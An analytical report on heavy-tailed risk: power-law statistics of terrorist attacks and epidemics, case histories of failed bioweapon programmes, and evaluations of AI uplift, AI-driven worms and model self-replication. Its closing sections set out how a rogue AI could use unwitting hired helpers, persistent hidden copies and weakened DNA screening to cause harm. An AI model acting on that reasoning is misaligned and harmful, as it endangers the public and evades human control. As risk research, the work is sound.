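| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (as in 1998–2002) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (as in 2007) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

On any of the curves, fewer attacks make a very large one less likely. This supports managed-threat doctrine, because ordinary policing also reduces the risk of a catastrophe, as long as the exponent stays the same.

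No attack on that scale occurred. If the rate of attacks over the decade was close to the middle row, this tells us very little, because the three curves gave a 54% to 81% chance of that outcome. But the number of attacks peaked in the middle of the decade. If the true rate was closer to the bottom row, the chance of avoiding a second 9/11 was only 6% to 36%, which would count mildly against the power law. Clauset and Young had made a bolder forecast in 2005. They told Physics World, in *Global terrorism follows a power law*, that if nothing changed, another attack at least as severe as 9/11 could be expected within seven years, but none occurred in that time.

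Gentry White's *Discussion* of the 2013 paper gives a good example of how wrong such forecasts can be. Nobody had assassinated a US president before 1865, so someone forecasting from the record in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. Someone forecasting in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

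### Whether the tail stops

The power law has no ceiling, and none is visible in the data. Clauset and Young found that before 1998 the frequency of attacks fell faster above 87 deaths, and suggested that the limits of technology might be the cause. It would have been easy to mistake this faster decline for a ceiling. The deadliest attack in that period killed 329 people, but within four years of the period's end another attack killed about eight times as many.

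Like White's, George Mohler's *Discussion* (2013) was one of six commentaries that the journal printed with Clauset and Woodard's paper. Mohler calculates that, under their power law, the largest of 994 attacks has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 37,000. With an exponent of 2.2, which some of the resampled data gave, those figures rise to 37,000 and 130,000. Mohler asks whether anyone could kill so many people with knives or guns. If not, the power law must fail somewhere for those weapons, though the data do not show where.

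He also found that, among the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings, frequency falls faster than the fitted line predicts as death tolls rise. When he gave bombings with more than 80 deaths their own steeper line, the estimated chance that a bombing would have been as deadly as 9/11 fell from 37% to about 4%. The steeper drop could be the start of a ceiling for explosives, but it could also be chance, since it depends on 43 bombings. The error ranges are also of limited help. Cui, Rohe and Zhang's *Discussion* (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data where the true probability was known. In two of six set-ups, ranges that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

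A more direct test for a ceiling does exist. Reich and Porter, in a further *Discussion* (2013), describe a family of curves with a shape parameter ξ. If ξ is positive, attack sizes have no upper limit. If it is negative, the largest possible attack is

largest attack = μ − σ ÷ ξ

where μ is the cut-off and σ sets the scale. Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, had already used a close relative of this method on the deadliest day in each half-year from 1968 to 2006, and they got both answers. With the raw death tolls, ξ was positive, so there was no ceiling. With the logarithms of the death tolls it was negative, so there was one. The logarithmic version treats more of the growth in attack sizes as a trend over time, and less of it as the luck of the draw.

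Mohtadi and Murshid thought it was reasonable to assume a ceiling on deaths because nearly all terrorists use conventional weapons, and they put the credible worst case at 5,000 to 10,000 deaths. I think they were probably right about conventional weapons, but their reason rests on knowledge of what bombs and guns can do, not on the statistics.

Mohtadi and Murshid disagree with the power-law researchers mainly about whether the distribution of attack sizes changes over time. They expect it to change because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adopt new tactics and weapons. They found that the worst single-day toll grew by 6.8% a year, or about twelvefold over the period. Clauset and colleagues, using much the same records, found that the shape of the distribution had barely changed.

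Both could be right, because the largest of many attacks tends to be larger than the largest of a few, even if nothing else changes. Clauset and Young found that the average gap between recorded attacks with casualties fell from 28 days in early 1968 to under 12 hours in 2004, at least a 56-fold increase in frequency. With a fixed exponent of 2.4, that increase alone would make the typical largest attack about 18 times as deadly. Some of the increase reflects better record-keeping, but the twelvefold trend comes from the same records. The growth in the worst attacks is therefore weak evidence that terrorists became more capable.

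A change of weapon could matter more. Bombs and guns account for 87% of the attacks that Clauset and colleagues studied, so the overall exponent mostly describes those weapons. Counting injuries as well as deaths, they found exponents of 2.52 for explosives, 2.37 for firearms and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. An exponent of 1.5 is in the range where the ceiling determines the mean, but this estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and they warn that the recorded toll for the largest of them is too high.

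Mohtadi and Murshid compiled 450 incidents involving chemical, biological or radiological materials and found a similar pattern. They estimated the yearly chance of a day with 1,000 dead or injured at 28% from these materials and 56% from conventional weapons. For a day with 10,000 dead or injured, the estimates were 8% from these materials and 3% from conventional weapons. They call the analysis crude, and most of those casualties would be injuries. Still, when attackers switch from conventional weapons to these materials, the probability of an attack may fall more slowly as its size increases.

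### What later attacks add

In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) tested the pattern on far more data. They fitted a power law to each of 273 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016, and to each of 60 terrorist groups active after 1997. The exponents for the conflicts averaged 2.5, and 95% of them were between 1.6 and 4.0. The exponents for the terrorist groups also clustered near 2.5.

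To test whether the pattern could predict anything, they used the exponents from a random third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the others, for example how many events would kill at least 20 people for every one that killed at least 40. They repeated this 1,000 times. For middling sizes, the predictions typically succeeded in more than 80% of the conflicts. The predictions succeeded less often for the largest events, which have the least data and are the ones relevant to whether there is a ceiling.

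In 50 of the 273 conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people. Spagat and colleagues conclude that such conflicts can still produce very large events, and that no modern conflict seems limited to small ones. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. In Northern Ireland, only a handful of attacks killed more than ten people, and none killed as many as 30. With an exponent of 2.5, even ten attacks that each killed more than ten people would have less than a one in three chance of including one that killed 100, so Northern Ireland's record would probably look the same with or without a ceiling. It is still sensible for a government to prepare for a larger attack than it has seen.

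Two attacks since 2013 have killed more than 1,000 people each. Islamic State murdered captured Iraqi recruits near Tikrit in June 2014, and Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The MIPT database would have counted the second as many separate attacks, because the attackers struck many places. At the 2007 rate of attacks, the fitted power law implies an attack with at least 1,000 deaths about every four years, so two in thirteen years is, if anything, slightly fewer than expected. Both groups had thousands of fighters and controlled territory, which makes them closer to armies than to the small cells that most counterterrorism deals with.

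The exponent may also have shifted locally. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) reports exponents of about 2.0 to 2.5 for violence in the region, with a change after 7 October. Its calculation for the fighting in Gaza uses an exponent of 2, which implies that large events are more common than they would be at 2.5.

Deaths from terrorism fell by 28% in 2025, to 5,582 in 2,944 attacks, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), as reported in ASIS International's *Terrorism Incidents and Deaths Dropped in 2025* (2026). That is fewer than two deaths per attack, and there was no large attack of global reach that year. But the distribution of attack sizes has such a heavy tail that one such year is little evidence about the risk of very large attacks.

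### Why large attacks are rare

When the commentators asked why they had relied on a power law, Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that it was the only tail model with a published mechanism. The two published mechanisms suggest different reasons why attacks stay small.

Clauset and colleagues proposed a race between planning and detection. Suppose that the number of people a plot could kill grows by a fixed percentage with each month of planning, and that each month also brings a fixed risk that the police intervene or the plotters give up. Few plots survive long enough to become large, and the sizes of those that go ahead follow a power law with

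α = 1 + (rate at which plots fail) ÷ (rate at which their potential size grows)

If half the surviving plots fail in the time it takes their potential death toll to double, α is 2. For α to be 2.4, about 62% must fail. Clauset and colleagues point out that planning for 9/11 is thought to have begun in 1996, while the men who tried to copy the London bombings of July 2005 prepared for about two weeks, and their bombs failed.

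Clauset and colleagues call the model a toy, but it implies that if attackers could plan twice as fast without the authorities catching them any sooner, α would fall from 2.4 to 1.7. The ceiling would then largely determine the expected harm, and limiting the number of attackers would no longer be enough.

The other mechanism concerns the size of groups. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, extended an earlier model by Neil Johnson and colleagues. It makes five assumptions:

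1. There is a large and constant pool of radicalised people. New recruits immediately replace anyone who is killed, arrested or leaves.
2. These people form cells, which may contain one person or many.
3. Any two cells can merge. The chance is proportional to the product of their sizes, because that is the number of possible relationships between their members.
4. Any cell of two or more people can break up into individuals.
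5. Any cell can attack at any time, and the number of people it kills is proportional to its size.

Eventually, merging and breaking up balance out, and the mix of cell sizes stays roughly stable. In a pool of 1,000 people, about 500 would be on their own, and the rest would form roughly 62 pairs, 21 groups of three and some larger cells, including six with ten or more members. For larger cells, the number with k members is proportional to k^(−5/2). Since deaths are proportional to cell size, attack sizes have the same exponent, 2.5, which is close to the measured 2.4.

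The exponent does not depend on how cells break up. The proportion of attacks that are large stays the same whether a cell splits over a quarrel or the police break it up, because its former members soon join other cells. Clauset and Wiegel conclude that breaking up cells may not make attacks less severe in the long run unless governments also shrink the pool of recruits or stop cells from merging.

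In this model, an attacker needs many people to kill many people, so the size of the pool sets a ceiling on deaths. That may be roughly true of guerrilla warfare, but it is doubtful for terrorism, since 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 9/11. Clauset and Wiegel accept that most of their assumptions are untested, and that matching one exponent supports their model only indirectly. Arresting plotters sooner makes large attacks a smaller share of the total in the planning model, but leaves their share unchanged in the merging model.

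### Three attempts at something worse

Neither model explains why terrorists have not used a biological weapon to kill thousands. After the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo in 1995, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions roughly 25 years later. They had failed, like the forecasts of nuclear terrorism. Years without such an attack cannot rule out a low yearly chance of one, and the people who came closest to carrying one out provide better evidence.

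Few terrorist groups have had better resources than Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. Its legal status as a religion also made the police cautious.

After failing in elections, Aum set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and started with biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, in The Strategist, recounts that Aum released a toxin that year at several sites, including some near Japan's parliament, and nobody noticed. In 1993 Aum released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell and some pets died, but no people were hurt.

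Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of these failures for the Center for a New American Security, published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). His team interviewed important members of the group, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Danzig stressed practical skill when he presented the findings, saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Trained chemists could rely more on written instructions.

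Aum also made the work harder for itself. Its leaders were suspicious and easily distracted, and moved staff to new projects before earlier ones had succeeded. The scientists were short of food and sleep, and regularly took LSD. They might have noticed their mistakes sooner if Aum could have hired freely and asked outsiders for advice, as a normal laboratory can, but doing either would have revealed what it was doing.

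Aum's chemical programme did kill people. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum had rushed the attack because its leaders expected police raids, which began two days later and ended the weapons programmes.

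Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure had not discouraged Aum. Lack of skill delayed the group for five years, but only arrests stopped it. With a few more years and better management, it might have done much more damage.

**Al-Qaeda.** Before 2001, al-Qaeda had a refuge in Afghanistan beyond the reach of any hostile police force, which Aum had lacked. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, started a biological programme there around 1999. Al-Qaeda had no suitable specialist, so he had to find one outside the group. A Pakistani government scientist looked for materials through his professional contacts but did not deliver what Zawahiri wanted. A Malaysian with an American science degree then worked near Kandahar for several months in 2001. The American-led invasion that autumn ended the work before it had produced a weapon, and the Malaysian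 authorities arrested him in December.

The tiny budget that Mueller and Stewart quote suggests the leaders never gave the programme much priority. However, an official American inquiry reported in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies had realised.

Al-Qaeda also had to consider other people's reactions. The 9/11 Commission reported that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and several senior al-Qaeda members had opposed attacking the United States. Those who feared retaliation were right, as the Taliban lost power within three months of the attacks. In 2005 Zawahiri wrote to al-Qaeda's commander in Iraq that ordinary Muslims would never accept the filmed killing of hostages. He was prepared to give up some violence to keep their support. Neither fear of retaliation nor the need for popular support prevented 9/11, so both are weaker limits than lack of skill or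 arrest.

Weeks after 9/11, someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

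If the FBI was right, Ivins avoided most of the problems that defeated the other two. He already had the skill, his job gave him the materials, and he had no accomplices who might betray him. Investigators took almost seven years to identify him and spent much of that time on the wrong man, so he could have attacked again.

Other factors kept the death toll at five. The sender disclosed the contents in the letters, which helped those exposed get treatment quickly and may mean that the sender did not want to kill as many people as possible. The sender was also one person with limited time and material. And anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the harm stayed close to the letters.

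Since then, attackers in Western countries have mostly worked alone. *Key Findings of the Global Terrorism Index 2026 report* (Human Progress, 2026) quotes figures from the index showing that lone actors carried out 93% of fatal attacks there over several recent years. Lone actors are hard to detect, but very few have specialist training or access to dangerous materials.

### Questions to ask of any hostile actor

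The limits on these attackers reinforced one another. A group without the right skills has to recruit, and every recruit might inform on it. If each member has a 2% chance per year of giving the group away, a group of ten has an 82% chance of staying secret for a year, but a group of a hundred has a 13% chance. Someone who already has the skills avoids both problems, as the anthrax letters suggest. Removing one limit can therefore weaken the others.

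The same questions apply to any hostile actor, human or not:

1. **Skill.** Does the actor already have the practical skill that the attack requires? If not, how quickly can it learn, and does it recognise its own mistakes? Aum spent years on biology without succeeding.
2. **Secrecy and size.** How many participants does the attack need, and how likely is each to expose the others? Human groups become easier to detect as they grow.
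3. **Materials.** What physical things must the actor obtain, and who controls them? Al-Qaeda had to search for them, while a laboratory scientist could reach them at work.
4. **Supporters.** Whose money, shelter or approval does the actor need, and what would make those people withdraw it? Al-Qaeda worried about this more than Aum did.
5. **Retaliation.** What does the actor have that its enemies could destroy, and does it care about losing it? A government with territory has a great deal to lose, and a lone attacker whom nobody can identify has much less to fear.
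6. **Arrest.** Can the authorities find the actor and stop it for good, and can they do so faster than its plans grow? Arresting Aum's leaders ended its weapons programmes because nobody could replace them.

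## Biological weapons: the size of epidemics and tests of AI assistance

A contagious disease does most of its damage after the attacker has finished, so the death toll depends on how easily the infection passes between people, how often it kills them, and how soon anyone responds. The harm from a bomb depends on what the attacker built and where they put it, because nearly all the damage happens when it goes off. A lack of skill or money can stop an attacker from starting an outbreak, but it does little to limit one that has started.

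### How an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that each case infects. If R is 2, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, compared with about 3,300 if R is 1.5. If R is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after an average of ten cases in total. The number of people an attacker infects at the start matters much less. At an R of 2, infecting ten times as many would put the outbreak only a little over three rounds ahead.

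This helps explain why epidemics have such a heavy tail. As *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* points out, growth rates can vary quite modestly between outbreaks while death tolls vary enormously, because exponential growth magnifies small differences. Suppose that deaths are proportional to e^(rT), where r is the growth rate and T is how long the outbreak grows before something stops it. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that higher rates become steadily rarer, the death tolls follow a power law with

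α = 1 + 1 ÷ (m × T)

A slow response therefore lowers the exponent. If α is 1.6, halving T raises α to 2.2, and above 2 the mean toll depends far less on the harm ceiling. The model is crude, since real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid one another. But it suggests that a faster response reduces the average toll and also makes the largest epidemics rarer relative to small ones.

### What past epidemics show

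Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method they had used for wars to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For the 25 that killed more than about 200,000, the exponent α is about 1.6, similar to the exponent for wars, so the mean would again be infinite without a ceiling. With a ceiling set at the world population, then 7.7 billion, the shadow mean for these large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, against a recorded average of 13.9 million.

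They conclude that nobody should compare deaths from infectious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which have no such tail. The same objection applies to comparing a biological attack with drowning in a bathtub.

To allow for bad records, Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times. The tail stayed just as heavy. The small number of large epidemics is a bigger problem than bad records. The range within two standard errors of their estimate of α is about 1.4 to 2.7, which includes values where the mean is finite even without a ceiling.

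Álvaro Corral raised a different objection in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). Corral fitted the same data with a log-normal curve, where the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The log-normal curve has a finite mean and fits all 72 epidemics well. For the 21 largest, the data can't distinguish it from a power law. Corral also found that the power-law exponent keeps rising as more small epidemics are left out, as it would if the data were log-normal.

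This dispute matters less for the harm ceiling than it seems. About 1 in 260 epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people would kill more than a billion on Cirillo and Taleb's curve, and about 1 in 400 would on Corral's. Corral's curve also gives a small chance to epidemics that kill more people than exist, so it provides no evidence of a ceiling either.

A larger collection gives a similar exponent. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, to see how diseases behave when medicine does not stop them. They measured intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year, rather than total deaths.

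| Data | α | How much rarer events of at least ten times the size are | Harm in each tenfold band, relative to the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and colleagues) | 2.4 | about 24 times | 0.4 |
| Epidemics, by intensity (Marani and colleagues) | 1.7 | 5 times | 1.9 |
| Epidemics, by deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1.6 | 4 times | 2.4 |

The most intense epidemic in the data, the influenza of 1918 to 1920, killed 5.7 people per thousand each year. At the rate at which epidemics began between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect one that intense about every 400 years. The same calculation for the years around 1918 gives 91 years, because epidemics began more often then.

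In a conference abstract from earlier in 2021, Marani and colleagues estimated that if a vaccine takes a year to arrive, a pandemic that kills most of the world's people should occur on average at least once every 12,000 years. That natural risk would be more than 80 times the strictest limit on the regulators' scale. But the estimate extrapolates the curve to an intensity nearly 90 times greater than any in the data. They chose intensity partly because it has no upper bound, so the analysis could not have found a ceiling if there were one.

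The worst epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Black Death of the fourteenth century, killed perhaps a third of the people then alive. Humanity recovered, and no epidemic in 2,500 years has come close to killing everyone. A natural epidemic can therefore be far worse than any terrorist attack without being an unrecoverable loss.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to an engineered disease. A natural disease persists if it spreads, whether or not it kills, but an attacker might want a disease that does both. An attacker could also start outbreaks in several places at once, and health authorities would then lose the warning they usually get from the first city affected. On the other hand, engineered diseases may spread poorly, and most of the historical victims lived before modern medicine. Old epidemics are evidence that a contagious disease can kill hundreds of millions of people,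 but they can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to make such a disease or how often attacks would occur, because those depend on people's intentions and abilities.

### What written tests measure

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make working biological weapons because it lacked practical skill. AI systems might supply some of that skill. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, and the easiest way to look for it is to test the system on exam questions.

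The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often one that has gone wrong, and lists four to ten statements about it. Test-takers earn credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8% on 322 of these questions, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. The 36 expert virologists who sat the test averaged 22.1%.

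Other written tests gave similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an earlier OpenAI model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. OpenAI uses four tests, including the virology one, to judge whether a model could help novices, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three. It fell short on the fourth, which asks how to correct errors in published laboratory procedures, scoring 41% while the stronger PhD scientists scored 54%. OpenAI may drop two of the other three tests because they have become too easy to measure further progress.

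The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the virology test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in their version, so scores from different developers are not always comparable.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Most trials published before 2025 tested written planning, using models that are now long out of date.

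Anthropic ran another planning trial in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Some participants could use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. According to a description of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, and it released the model with stronger protections. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no comparable trial at six other developers as of July 2025. OpenAI was similarly cautious in its *ChatGPT agent* card, treating that system as a high biological risk while saying it had no definitive evidence.

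In 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, this time asking for a virology procedure. The page *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that plans by people with only the internet contained an average of 11.6 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for plans by people with the model. That is a large improvement, but a plan with four critical failures would presumably still not work. Graders can also only count mistakes that appear in the written plan.

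The research organisation Active Site tested AI assistance in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from three leading companies, without the usual biological safety filters, and limited the other 76 to ordinary websites. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

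Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them. Hong and colleagues also provided a stocked, working laboratory, which an attacker would have to arrange. The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have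 since surpassed.

### Why the exams and the laboratory disagree

In an exam, the AI gets a clear question from an expert, with the relevant facts already picked out. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without the background may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. In the trial, models often gave wrong answers on the genetic design work, and the novices with AI ordered the right materials no more often than those without it.

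Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

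The number of steps widens the gap. If a procedure has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the whole procedure works 11% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 95% for three of those steps, the figure rises only to 18%, because the other seven still fail as often. The trial's detailed records are consistent with this. At 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, but no more of them finished the core sequence.

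Uplift could therefore also rise quickly once AI helps with the steps that now cause most failures. If every step in the example succeeded 95% of the time, the whole procedure would work 60% of the time.

### Known weapons and new ones

Helping novices with known weapons mainly increases the number of capable attackers, while helping experts design new weapons could raise the harm ceiling itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both make this distinction when they decide how dangerous a model is. By late 2026, both treated their best models as possibly able to help novices but judged that the models fell short of the threshold for help with new weapons.

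OpenAI tested Astra on four kinds of biological prediction, using unpublished laboratory results for three of them. Astra scored below the warning threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI says the thresholds are preliminary, and they are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

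Anthropic relies more on human judgment. In June 2026, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. None of the specialists rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

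In a second, less reassuring exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists' teams scored slightly better overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The teams only produced plans, so the exercise has the same weakness as the earlier planning trials.

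The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons but criticises the evidence for it. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, only three of them rated chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological assessment. The review also estimates that human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may be more capable than its score indicates.

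### An AI that needs hands

All of these tests measure how much AI helps people. A rogue AI already has the knowledge but cannot do the physical work itself, so it would need people to do that work, suppliers to provide materials, or automated laboratories that take instructions from software. OpenAI's highest risk level includes a model that completes the full engineering cycle "without human intervention", which is close to this case. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed well at computer-based tasks, including writing code to run a laboratory robot, but still needed human input because of its weak judgement.

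The case that this restores a ceiling starts with the laboratory trial, in which few untrained people finished even with AI help and good equipment. A rogue AI that recruited untrained people would have similar workers. Trained people are harder to recruit and more likely to understand what they are making. Any helper or supplier might go to the police, as in human conspiracies. Even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has to wait for cells to grow. Finally, a rogue AI that depends on people to maintain its computers and power stations has a good reason not to kill them.

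Hiring and deception weaken most of these points. A conspirator in a human group usually knows the purpose, while an AI could divide the work among strangers who each see an ordinary-looking part of it. A hundred unwitting helpers who each have a 0.2% chance per year of exposing a plot are no more likely to give it away than ten conspirators with a 2% chance each. The AI may not need to deceive anyone, because people who already want a weapon might welcome a capable partner. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

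Persistence also raises the risk. Police could arrest Aum's leaders, but a rogue AI with copies on undiscovered machines can hire someone else and try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If defenders trace and remove every copy after half of the failures, the AI has about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. If they do so after only one failure in twenty, the chance is about 51%.

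The need for people to do the physical work makes a biological attack less likely, but it has little effect on how many people would die in one, because the disease would spread just as well whoever released it. In the hazard model, this need lowers q, perhaps by a lot. It is a weaker protection than the ceiling on bombs, which limits how many people even a successful attacker can kill, and it would shrink as laboratories became more automated.

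### Screening orders and catching outbreaks early

Many companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking those orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. Good screening also checks who the customer is, which is useful against an AI that has to act through someone else. Because screening restricts access to materials, it could stop even an attacker who has all the necessary skill.

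AI may also weaken screening. When SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed, the model defeated one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, and the normal version refused the task. But refusals restrain only copies that still have their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers its latest model to the public with strong biological protections, and without some of them only to approved organisations. Neither refusals nor restricted access would control a stolen or escaped copy. Screening also needs to cover nearly every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that does not check.

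Outbreak detection is a better candidate than screening for lowering the ceiling, because it reduces the deaths from an attack that succeeds, whereas screening reduces the chance of an attack. Health agencies can look for unusual infections in hospital samples and wastewater before doctors notice a pattern. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner means facing one-eighth as many cases. The benefit depends on how people respond to the warning. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which found that, in some countries, COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people if nobody had restricted its spread.

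An eightfold reduction is very large for a single epidemic, but its effect on the risk of extreme tolls is rather small when the distribution of epidemic sizes has this kind of tail. At an exponent of 1.6, epidemics at least eight times as large are only about 3.5 times rarer, so society would still face tolls as large as before, about 3.5 times less often. To lower the harm ceiling, a response would have to stop the worst outbreaks as reliably as the average ones, including several at once, and no country has yet had to show that it can do this.

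## Experiments on hacking, self-replication and self-improvement

An AI system needs people to grow a virus for it, but it can attack computers by itself. Because it also runs on computers, it can use hacking both to do damage and to obtain more machines. The size of a rogue AI population depends on how well it can hack and copy itself. Whether its harm ceiling stays fixed depends mostly on whether its copies become more capable. Researchers tested all of these abilities in 2026, usually against deliberately easy targets.

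### Hacking a whole network

A real intrusion takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at one often gets no further. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues therefore tested an AI on a complete network. They simulated 33 machines of kinds a company might own, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and gave them common security flaws. Then they released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and left it alone for seven days. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) chose the worm's attacks. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip (GPU).

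Over 15 runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. In the longest chain, the last copy was seven generations removed from the first. Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws stopped them. This worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings.

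In at least one run, the worm captured an industrial controller. This is weak evidence about industry because the controller was simulated and unprotected, and a working power station has operators who can intervene by hand. Guan and colleagues also planted the flaws themselves, but they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the work, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

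The worm's use of a free model matters because copies outside anyone's control will mostly run such models unless someone steals a better one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared free models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. If the gap holds, keeping the strongest models private gives defenders about half a year before free models catch up. Progress can also jump. Epoch's June review of Claude Mythos Preview found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. After such a jump, defenders have the same half-year to deal with a much larger change.

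### Models that copy themselves

Copying a model is harder than breaking into a computer, because the attacker also has to move very large files and get them working on an unfamiliar machine. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills involved, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The models succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that none was yet a credible threat. In tests of the same ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate without being prompted.

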